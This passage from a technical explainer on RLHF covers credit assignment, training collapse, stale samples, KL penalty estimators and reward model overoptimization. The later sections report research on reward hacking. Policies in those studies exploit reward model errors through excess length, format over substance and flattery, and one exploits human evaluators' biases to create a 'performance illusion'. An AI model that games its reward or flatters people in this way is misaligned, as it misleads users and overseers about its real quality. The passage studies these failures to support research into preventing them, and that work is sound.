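In World 1, always taking action 1 would earn 1 on average and always taking action 0 would earn 0.5, so action 1 is better by half a point. In World 2, action 1 is worse by half a point. Both worlds produce identical records, and collecting more wouldn't show which world is the real one, because the combinations that would distinguish them never occur.

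For an agent that uses tools, the hidden condition Z could be the state of a server that the text doesn't show. A single response from one fixed policy usually has no such condition. The policy chooses each token at random, with probabilities that depend only on the visible text, so given that text, the choice can't be correlated with a hidden factor that affects the score. Other tokens that the policy might have chosen also have a real chance of appearing in other samples. With enough responses that share the same beginning, we can then tell which token leads to higher scores.

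The problem can return when the records combine several policies. Suppose an older version of the policy always writes "first" at some point and a newer one always writes "overall", and each continues well from its own word. If the records don't include the version, the version has the same role as Z. Both words earn high scores, but the records don't show how the newer version would have continued from "first". Details of the text-generation software can cause a similar problem if they affect both the token and what follows.

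Restarting from the same point solves this. Zhang shows that if both tokens start from the same restored state, and the same policy writes the continuations and the same reward model scores them, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the token's effect. But this effect always depends on what the token is compared with. In "never dull", replacing "dull" with "fun" lowers the score by two points, while deleting it lowers the score by one. Both numbers are correct but measure different effects, and the Shapley share of zero measures something else again.

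Zhang therefore treats value models, judges and ratios between policies as predictions of credit until someone checks them against actual continuations. Attention weights, prefix scores and reward-model gradients need the same check. To test the credit assigned to "until" in the sentence about Pluto, one would let the policy finish the answer many times after that word and many times after a specified alternative, then compare the average scores.

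## Why does training stall or collapse?

Training can fail even if the reward model is right about every response. The reward may hardly rise, or it may rise for a while and then drop within a few updates. Here we look for causes in the optimization itself, leaving aside the loss of entropy described earlier and collapse from exploiting the reward model's errors.

### When the reward model barely separates responses

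The policy gradient weights each response by its reward minus the average. If the responses that the policy usually writes all score about the same, these weights are close to zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality puts a limit on the gradient for a prompt x:

$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]\big\| \le \sqrt{\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2}$$

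The first factor contains the reward variance, which measures how much the scores vary across the policy's own responses. When this variance is tiny, the gradient is also tiny.

A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that training will be slow, because the gradient could grow after a few steps. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that it can't grow quickly. When the reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the objective is flat around the starting policy. The time until the average reward has risen by a fixed amount is at least on the order of

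$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}[r_\phi(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to progress on any reward, including the true one. It assumes exact gradients and a very small learning rate.

Accuracy, the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly, doesn't appear in the bound. It depends only on the order of the scores, while the variance depends on the distances between them. Take three responses and two reward models:

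| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Reward model 1 | 0.01 | 0 | −1 |
| Reward model 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Reward model 1 ranks every pair of responses correctly, while reward model 2 ranks B and C in the wrong order. Suppose the policy writes A and B half the time each and almost never writes C. If the policy has one logit per response, the gradient for A's logit is π(A) times the difference between A's reward and the average reward. That is 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 with model 1 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with model 2, so A's logit rises 100 times as fast with the less accurate model. Multiplying all of model 1's scores by 100 would make the two gradients equal, but C would then score −100, and a single sample of C would cause a very large update.

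For a policy that produces B and C half the time each and almost never A, model 1 clearly separates B from C and trains the policy to prefer B, while model 2 trains it to prefer C. Which reward model is better for training therefore depends on which responses the policy produces. Razin and colleagues prove general versions of both results for policies with one logit per response. For any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, while some almost completely inaccurate one makes it fast because it scores one good response far above the rest.

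They tested this with Pythia-2.8B and RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts. A strong public reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of prompts whose comparison pairs came from the starting policy instead of the dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate but slow teacher by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. All the rewards were on the same scale:

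| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's responses | Accuracy, dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to policy's pairs only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Fitted to dataset's pairs only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, differences shrunk | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the shrunken reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, one of the fitted reward models worked better than the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of them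 built to be slow, so they are more useful as an illustration of the theorem than as an estimate of the effect's size elsewhere.

The advantage of high variance was also temporary. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under a fitted reward model and could fall. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the best one depended on the starting policy. The model with the lowest score on RewardBench, a test of accuracy, had the highest variance for every policy. High variance speeds up training towards outputs the reward model scores highly, so training with this model raised its own reward most, but this gain did not carry over to the true reward.

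### Noise from long responses and value models

Noise in the gradient can start a collapse. If every token's contribution to the gradient is independent and equally noisy, the total noise grows with the square root of the response's length. A 500-token response therefore has about 3.2 times as much noise as a 50-token one, while the effect of one decisive phrase stays the same. The reward and the size of the gradient then jump from batch to batch. Chen and colleagues attribute much of RLHF's instability to this, but the evidence for their remedy, assigning credit to whole sentences, was weak. Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments better support another remedy, comparing several responses to each prompt.

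A value model replaces some of this noise with its own errors. In the long reasoning runs described earlier, these errors caused responses to suddenly become shorter. Setting λ to 1 limits the effect of the errors, and RLOO and GRPO avoid them by not using a value model. However, *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO has to wait for the slowest response in each group before it can update on that group, so the other responses grow stale if training continues in the meantime.

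### Where the probability goes after a bad response

A response with a negative advantage becomes less likely, and its probability has to go somewhere. For a policy that stores one logit z per token, an update of size η on a sampled token y changes the logits by

$$\Delta z_v = \eta A\,\big(\mathbb{1}[v = y] - \pi(v)\big)$$

With A = −1, every other token's logit rises in proportion to that token's current probability. Suppose the policy samples token 2 from the distribution below and η = 1:

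| | Token 1 | Token 2 (sampled, A = −1) | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% |
| After | 80.9% | 11.0% | 7.3% | 0.7% |

All the lost probability goes to token 1, although it received no score in this update. Tokens 3 and 4 also become less likely, even if one of them would have been the best choice.

Positive and negative updates also differ in how their size changes during training. Each update changes the sampled token's logit in proportion to 1 − π(y), so the change shrinks as a rewarded token approaches certainty but grows as a penalized token becomes rarer. This does little harm with fresh responses, because the policy rarely samples tokens it has made rare. With old responses, a penalized token can keep appearing in the batch, and each appearance lowers its probability further. PPO's clipping stops this once the token's probability has fallen by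 20%. The small positive constant that fixed the late collapse in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* also weakens negative updates.

Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe how negative advantages become harmful when the responses come from a slightly different distribution. Call the sampling distribution q and the trained policy p. The baseline argument from earlier, by which a constant advantage cancels on average, requires q and p to be equal. Otherwise

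$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big] = -\nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}[q \,\|\, p_\theta]$$

When the policy p differs from the sampling distribution q, a constant positive advantage pulls p towards q and a constant negative one pushes it away, regardless of which tokens are good. GRPO and RLOO balance the advantages over whole responses to a prompt, but after a mistake partway through a response, the expected advantage is negative and any gap between p and q tends to widen. Score centering subtracts the average gradient of log p under q at every position, which removes this effect whether the expected advantage there is positive or negative.

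### How small ratios multiply

Another correction for responses from the wrong distribution is importance weighting. It multiplies each response's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that wrote it. The ratio for a whole response is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the current policy gives each of 500 tokens just 1% more probability, the product is

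$$1.01^{500} \approx 145$$

If each token in a 500-token response is 1% less probable under the new policy than under the old one, the probability ratio for the whole response is about 0.007. In practice, some tokens become more probable and others less, so the changes partly cancel. If the changes are independent and about 1% in either direction, the ratio for a 500-token response is typically within a factor of 1.25 of one. For a response of 23,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1's average, it is typically within a factor of about 4.6.

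One extreme weight can drown out a batch. The effective sample size measures how many equally weighted responses would be as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 511 responses in a batch of 512 each have a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 145, the batch's effective sample size is about 20.

PPO and GRPO avoid the product by applying each token's ratio separately. This introduces some bias because the current policy might not have generated the text before that token. GSPO takes the geometric mean of the token ratios, which is 1.01 in the example above.

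### Stale samples

Running generation and training in parallel saves a lot of time, but the policy then learns from responses generated with older weights. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how much this harms training with a learned reward model in *Asynchronous RLHF*. They trained Pythia policies on TL;DR summaries and used a larger reward model as the judge. In each round, the policy generated N mini-batches of 512 responses and then trained on them one after another. A run had 256 updates, so with N = 64 the policy generated new responses only four times.

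PPO's win rate fell as N grew, although N = 1 and N = 2 gave similar results. All the runs lay on the same curve of win rate against divergence from the starting model. In these experiments, stale samples therefore stalled training by slowing the policy's progress along that curve, without lowering its win rate at a given divergence.

Online DPO tolerated stale samples best and was the only method to learn a reasonable amount at N = 64. Imitating the better of two responses tolerated staleness less well, so generating two responses per prompt doesn't explain online DPO's advantage. Larger policies also tolerated staleness better, while larger reward models made no difference. With only slightly stale samples, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model about 40% faster than in a synchronous run, and GPT-4 rated the two models equally good.

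Studies with program-checked rewards have found outright collapse. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics and refreshed the sampling weights after every S updates. The table gives the number of updates before the reward collapsed, which was the same for both models:

| Learning rate η | S = 8 | S = 16 | S = 32 |
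|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | no collapse | 160 | 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | no collapse | no collapse | 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends on the product Sη, with the boundary somewhere between 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ on this grid. Among runs that collapse, the number of updates before collapse depends only on the learning rate η, and the two always multiply to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The exact agreement partly reflects rounding, since the researchers could date a collapse only to a refresh of the weights, and most settings had a single run. For Qwen3-8B, the number of updates times the learning rate was also constant, but twice as large.

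Song and colleagues explain this as a feedback loop. Stale responses bias the update, and if the bias points in the direction the weights just moved, the next bias is larger. A higher Sη strengthens the loop. Once the loop sustains itself, the weights drift at a steady speed, and training collapses once they have moved a certain distance. Lowering the learning rate can therefore postpone a collapse without preventing it, and a long period of rising reward does not prove that training is stable.

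The training curves give little warning of a collapse. Song and colleagues measured how closely the direction of each gradient matched that of the previous one. Near the stability boundary, this alignment stayed as low as in healthy runs until shortly before the reward dropped. To prevent collapse, they choose S and the learning rate η together. At S = 32, training collapsed after 320 updates with a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, but was still stable after about 1,400 updates with a rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸.

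A drop in the effective sample size may be an earlier warning sign. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that such drops reliably predicted noisier gradients on mathematics, reasoning and tool use. The paper's method, VCPO, lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls and adds a baseline designed for stale samples. VCPO kept training stable with responses up to 128 updates old.

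Using each batch for several updates also makes samples stale. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* replaces PPO's clipping with a quadratic penalty on each token's ratio ρ:

$$\rho_t \hat A_t - \frac{|\hat A_t|}{2\varepsilon}(\rho_t - 1)^2$$

With an advantage of 1 and ε = 0.2, the push on ρ disappears at 1.2, as it does with clipping. At ρ = 1.5, clipping leaves the push at zero, while the penalty pulls the ratio back with a strength of 1.5. In an RLHF test with a learned reward model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 policy, the penalty raised RLOO's length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 7.3 to 11.3, while its Arena-Hard score fell slightly, from 21.8 to 20.1. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the starting model scored 59.6, ordinary RLOO 47.0 and the penalized version 55.6. The penalty preserved more of the model's earlier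 abilities, but this test doesn't show that it prevents collapse in RLHF, because the evidence that it prevents collapse comes from mathematics.

### When two programs compute different probabilities

Responses can come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained, even when the weights are up to date. Developers generate text with fast inference software and compute gradients with a separate training program. The two use different numerical precision and low-level routines, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Storing the inference weights in fewer bits saves time and memory but increases the difference.

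Li and colleagues separate this numerical error from staleness by evaluating the training program at the sampler's old weights:

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(y_t)}{q(y_t)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{p_\theta(y_t)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_t)}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{q(y_t)}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

If a token has a probability of 24% under the current policy, 20% in the training program at the old weights, and 21% in the sampler, the lag is ln(24/20) ≈ +0.18 and the discrepancy is ln(20/21) ≈ −0.05. In the reported runs, the discrepancy stayed roughly constant, but the lag grew as updates accumulated.

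They trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with program-checked answers. One sampler used 8-bit weights. Another never received new weights, so all its responses came from the starting model. The table shows how far each run ended from ordinary on-policy training, where 1 is the usual distance between two on-policy runs, together with test accuracy. The starting model's accuracy was 8.2%:

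| Correction | 8-bit sampler: distance | Accuracy | Stale sampler: distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy training, for comparison | 1.0 | 46.5% | 1.0 | 46.5% |
| None | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| Importance weights, capped at 2 | 0.7 | 43.2% | 4.5 | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 0.8 | 46.5% | 31.7 | 12.2% |
| Both | 1.1 | 46.0% | 2.1 | 32.0% |

Either correction was enough to handle the numerical discrepancy, but with stale responses, even both together left accuracy more than 14 points below on-policy training. Li and colleagues therefore also propose reusing old responses only until the effective sample size falls below half the batch, then refreshing the sampler and generating new ones. For Qwen3-1.7B, this prevented collapses that per-token corrections had not prevented.

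*Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the mismatch between the two programs changes during training rather than being a fixed numerical effect, and that lowering the learning rate on a schedule keeps the mismatch at a safe level. The two findings may be compatible, because 40 steps are too few to show a slow increase.

The mismatch can be much larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. A tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different subnetwork and abruptly change its probability. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the error behaves like a shift in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and is occasionally very large in these models. A shift of 1 raises a probability of 1% by a factor of 2.7, but a probability of 99% by less than 1%. A fixed cap on the ratio therefore never catches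 a large error on a confident token. The paper caps the shift instead. For three models trained with program-checked rewards, it reports that this gave the best average over five benchmarks among the corrections it compared. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, credits GSPO with stopping the collapses caused by using a separate ratio for each token in mixture-of-experts models.

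### A KL penalty with the wrong gradient

The penalty that should hold the policy near the reference model can itself destabilize training. Developers estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens, usually with one of three formulas. With u = π_ref(y_t)/π_θ(y_t), they are

$$K_1 = -\log u, \qquad K_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad K_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

The estimators K₁ and K₃ both equal the KL divergence on average, but K₃ is never negative and is less noisy. Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. The second option gives the wrong gradient because changing the weights changes which tokens the policy samples, while automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed.

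Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked out the gradients and trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with program-checked answers:

| Estimate | Where it enters | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K₁ | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K₁ | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K₃ | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at all four values of β |
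| K₃ | Loss | That of a different divergence | Stable |

When the K₁ estimate of the KL divergence is used as a penalty in the loss, its gradient is ∇log π_θ, which averages to zero, as a constant baseline's contribution does. The penalty therefore adds noise without restraining the policy. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) shows the symptom in a diffusion language model. The estimated KL divergence falls below zero, which is impossible for the true value, while the gradient keeps growing.

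K₃ in the reward fails because it penalizes tokens that the policy already samples too rarely. Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 10% and the policy has let it fall to 0.1%. K₁ is −4.6, so sampling the token earns a bonus that helps restore its probability. With K₃, which is +94.4, sampling the token brings a large penalty that lowers its probability further.

GRPO normally puts K₃ in the loss. At each token, K₃ follows the gradient of D_KL[π_ref ‖ π_θ], the divergence with the two models swapped. This keeps the policy from abandoning what the reference model often writes, so training remains stable. But putting K₁ in the reward produced better models. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training data. For Llama, they were 16% and 4%. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that K₂ has the correct gradient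 for each token's divergence, though not the correct value, so developers who want the penalty in the loss can use it. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of K₃ with the gradient of K₂.

A correct KL penalty also helps when the training responses are stale. When Shah and colleagues trained with responses from weights 5 to 20 updates old, runs without a KL penalty became unstable, while runs with K₁ in the reward or K₃ in the loss stayed stable. The derivations of these gradients don't depend on where the reward comes from, so they also hold for learned reward models, though the size of the gains may differ. The standard PPO recipe for RLHF already subtracts K₁ from the reward, so a developer who moves from PPO to GRPO's usual loss changes the penalty as well as the advantage estimate.

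## What happens to the reward model's judgement as the policy changes?

A run can avoid all of these failures and still make the policy worse because of proxy shift, the change in the reward model's accuracy as the policy's responses move away from those that people compared. The compared responses often come from the starting policy. The new responses are also a biased sample, because training favours high-scoring responses, and some of these score highly only because the reward model overrates them.

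### Why high scores mislead

Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent random error. Both are normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 1 for quality and 0.5 for the error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of a response with a known score:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}] = \text{score} \times \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

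Here the fraction is 0.8, so a response that scores 3 has an expected quality of 2.4, and one that scores 5 has an expected quality of 4. The score rises more than quality does, but higher-scoring responses are still better on average. Quality can fall as the score rises only if the errors behave differently than they do in this example.

Suppose, for example, that an answer of L hundred words has a true quality of 2L − L²/4, which is highest at 400 words, and that the starting policy writes answers of 100, 200 or 300 words. A reward model that scores answers with the straight line 0.83 + L predicts the quality of all three to within 0.17 and ranks them correctly. If the policy learns to write 700-word answers, the reward model gives them 7.8, but their true quality is 1.75, the same as at 100 words.

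More comparisons from the starting policy wouldn't help, because the line already fits that policy's answers about as well as a line can. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue more generally that the reward-model weights that best fit the starting policy's responses usually differ from those that best fit a later policy's. Even unlimited comparisons and training may therefore not lead to the best policy. The argument applies when the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly. A large network is far more flexible than a straight line, but its data is limited. For example, Razin and colleagues' reward model fitted only to a dataset's pairs was much less accurate on the policy's own responses.

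### Measuring the rise and fall

Researchers usually cannot afford enough human judgements to track true quality throughout training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore replaced people with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, which they called the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these pairs, optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

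They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy's weights alone, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. The other method was PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and a starting reward of zero, the gold reward followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

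The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between proxies, and this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. The researchers chose the formulas because they fitted the data well. They settled on the best-of-n formula using n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

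The reinforcement learning curve peaks where its derivative, α − β log d − β, is zero:

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, values chosen here for illustration, d* is e^{1.5}, or about 4.5:

| KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 81 | 9 | 1.09 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

At a KL divergence of 148, the policy is no better than when it started, although its proxy reward has kept rising. Reducing β slightly, to 0.3, shifts the peak greatly, to a KL divergence of 106 and a reward of 3.1. In the experiments, larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, while a single α fitted all proxy sizes for reinforcement learning.

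More data also helped. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and using four times as much data improved the gold reward, while training on the same data four times did not. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gold reward rose and fell at far higher KL divergence with PPO than with best-of-n, so equal divergence doesn't mean equal optimization across methods.

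One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 responses, by proxy score, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model therefore makes errors too, and the experiment can't reveal any flaw that a proxy copies from it. Gao and colleagues name this as the experiment's main limitation, because it measures the gap between the proxy and the labels but not the gap between the labels and what people really want.

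### What later studies confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve when GPT-4 win rates were used in place of gold rewards.

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true qualities of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses suits any given prompt. The gain in true quality from M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K then satisfies

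$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of N normally distributed values lies at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Additional labels therefore bring sharply diminishing returns. With p = 1, increasing the comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the limit by only 11%.

The researchers tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M. But log M explained 99.0%, so for that proxy the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. The researchers added comparisons in batches of 300 by adding prompts, so the effect of more labels includes the effect of more varied prompts.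 They used best-of-n and an ideal reweighting of sampled responses, and did not train a policy.

Quality falls less often than Gao and colleagues' curves might suggest. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-n with several learned reward models on tasks with checkable answers. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, accuracy did not clearly decline with any reward model when it received both question and answer. When one reward model received only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 instead of n = 64, then fell by 6 percentage points by n = 256. However, n = 256 corresponds to a KL divergence of only 4.5, so these results provide little evidence about long reinforcement learning runs.

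Reinforcement learning doesn't always inflate the reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps on scores from a judge model calibrated to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. It used an answer key only for evaluation. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout training. However, the run was short and the questions had definite answers, which makes "correct" easier to define than "preferred".

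### A small average error is not enough

Fluri and colleagues showed in general that low error on the training data doesn't guarantee a good policy. For example, suppose ordinary responses have a true quality of 0 and the reward model scores them correctly. One kind of bad response has a true quality of −5 but a score of +5, and the starting policy writes it once in a million times. The reward model's average error is then 0.00001, and a dataset of 200,000 responses from that policy has an 18% chance of containing even one example of the bad response.

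The closed-form optimum multiplies the bad response's relative probability by e^{5/β}, where β is the KL coefficient. The bad response makes up about 2% of the optimal policy's responses when β = 0.5 and 99.8% when β = 0.25. In the second case, the KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 14, since concentrating on a response with starting probability q produces a divergence of at most log(1/q). Song and colleagues' DPO and HyPO policies all had larger KL divergences than that.

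In this example, a stronger KL penalty does prevent the harm. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that it can fail altogether if the reward has heavy tails, meaning that the probability of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^{−at}. A policy can then move a small share s of its responses to scores above t. If such scores had a probability q before, the KL divergence is roughly s log(s/q). The table uses s = 10/t, which raises the average score by about 10 or more in every row:

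| Threshold t | Share moved above t | KL divergence if q = t⁻³ (heavy tail) | KL divergence if q = e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |

Under the heavy tail, the policy gets the same increase in reward with almost no KL divergence. In the last row, 9,999 of every 10,000 responses are unchanged, so true quality barely changes. Raising the KL coefficient doesn't rule out such policies. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

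The theorem proves that these useless policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect that in practice the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to both grow. Clipping the reward also rules out this particular failure, as long as it doesn't remove differences that matter.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

On the evidence so far, a policy probably can't raise its average reward much by occasionally producing responses with extreme scores while staying close to the original model. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama-7B-chat with an open reward model, Starling 7B, and the scores were approximately normal. The distribution of scores for random strings of tokens was harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but it was very improbable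 under the original model. Using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

Newer measurements also point to light tails. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026), the highest 20% of scores from a more recent reward model closely matched a normal distribution in every case shown. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) had to make its rewards artificially heavy-tailed because common open reward models looked light-tailed on familiar prompts. All these tests measure the reward model's scores, not its errors, and a sample can't rule out a heavy tail among responses too rare to appear in it.

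If tails are light, something else must explain the falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality. Suppose half of all responses are good, with a true quality of 1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other half are bad, with a quality of −1 and errors with a standard deviation of 2:

| Responses kept | Share that are good | Average true quality |
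|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 0 |
| Score above 1 | 76% | 0.52 |
| Score above 2 | 25% | −0.49 |
| Score above 3 | 0.1% | −1.00 |

Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n can end up worse than picking at random if the reward model's errors are normally distributed, and so light-tailed, but largest for poor responses. Mild selection can then improve quality while strong selection leaves almost only bad responses. In one of their simulated failures, the proxy reward still ranked responses correctly 82.8% of the time, so an ordinary accuracy test would not expose the problem. This explanation needs weaker assumptions than one based on heavy-tailed errors, but researchers have yet to measure how the errors of deployed reward models vary with response quality.

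### What the KL penalty and early stopping can do

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence, but at any given divergence the gold reward was the same as without a penalty. The proxy reward was higher, so the gap between the two rewards was wider. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings, and PPO's limits on each update already restrained the policy.

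Other experiments show that a KL penalty helps. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary reward model without a penalty exploited its errors, while a reward model trained to give cautious scores needed no penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that a KL penalty worked fairly well, but that penalizing large gradients worked better, especially with less accurate reward models. Lambert reports that KL divergence from a reference model is still the most popular form of regularization in RLHF as of 2026. Researchers have tried many alternatives and dropped them by the next round of research.

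Both defences require developers to know where true quality peaks. In the worked curve, changing the constant β from 0.4 to 0.3 moved the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to one of 106. Developers can't infer β from the proxy reward, which rises both before and after the peak, so they need a separate measurement, such as human judgements of recent responses. KL divergence is also a crude guide to quality, because a policy can change its wording a lot without becoming worse, or develop one harmful habit with little change in KL divergence.

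Neither defence makes the reward model more accurate on new responses. Retraining it with fresh labels can improve its accuracy, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the gains shrink with each repetition.

### Length, formatting and flattery

Policies tend to exploit features that correlate with quality in the training comparisons and are easy to produce more of. Length is the most familiar example. Gao and colleagues saw optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. Correcting for length doesn't solve the wider problem, because a policy penalized for one such feature can still exploit others. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence, but win rates still fell at high divergence, possibly more than before.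 Smaller models also relied more heavily on length.

A policy can similarly learn to favor format over substance. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example from school mathematics problems, where part of the reward was for the format of the answer. Without regularization, the policy focused on the format and its accuracy suffered. The format reward was explicit in this case, but a learned reward model may contain a similar bonus that nobody intended.

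Flattery is harder to correct than excess length because the people who supply the labels may like it. A longer answer that wastes a reader's time will eventually lose comparisons, but a reader may always prefer an answer that wrongly agrees with them. More labels of the same kind would then reinforce the reward model's mistake. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a related result from 2024, in which RLHF produced a "performance illusion". The policy learned to exploit biases in human evaluation, so people's impression of its performance no longer matched its actual performance.

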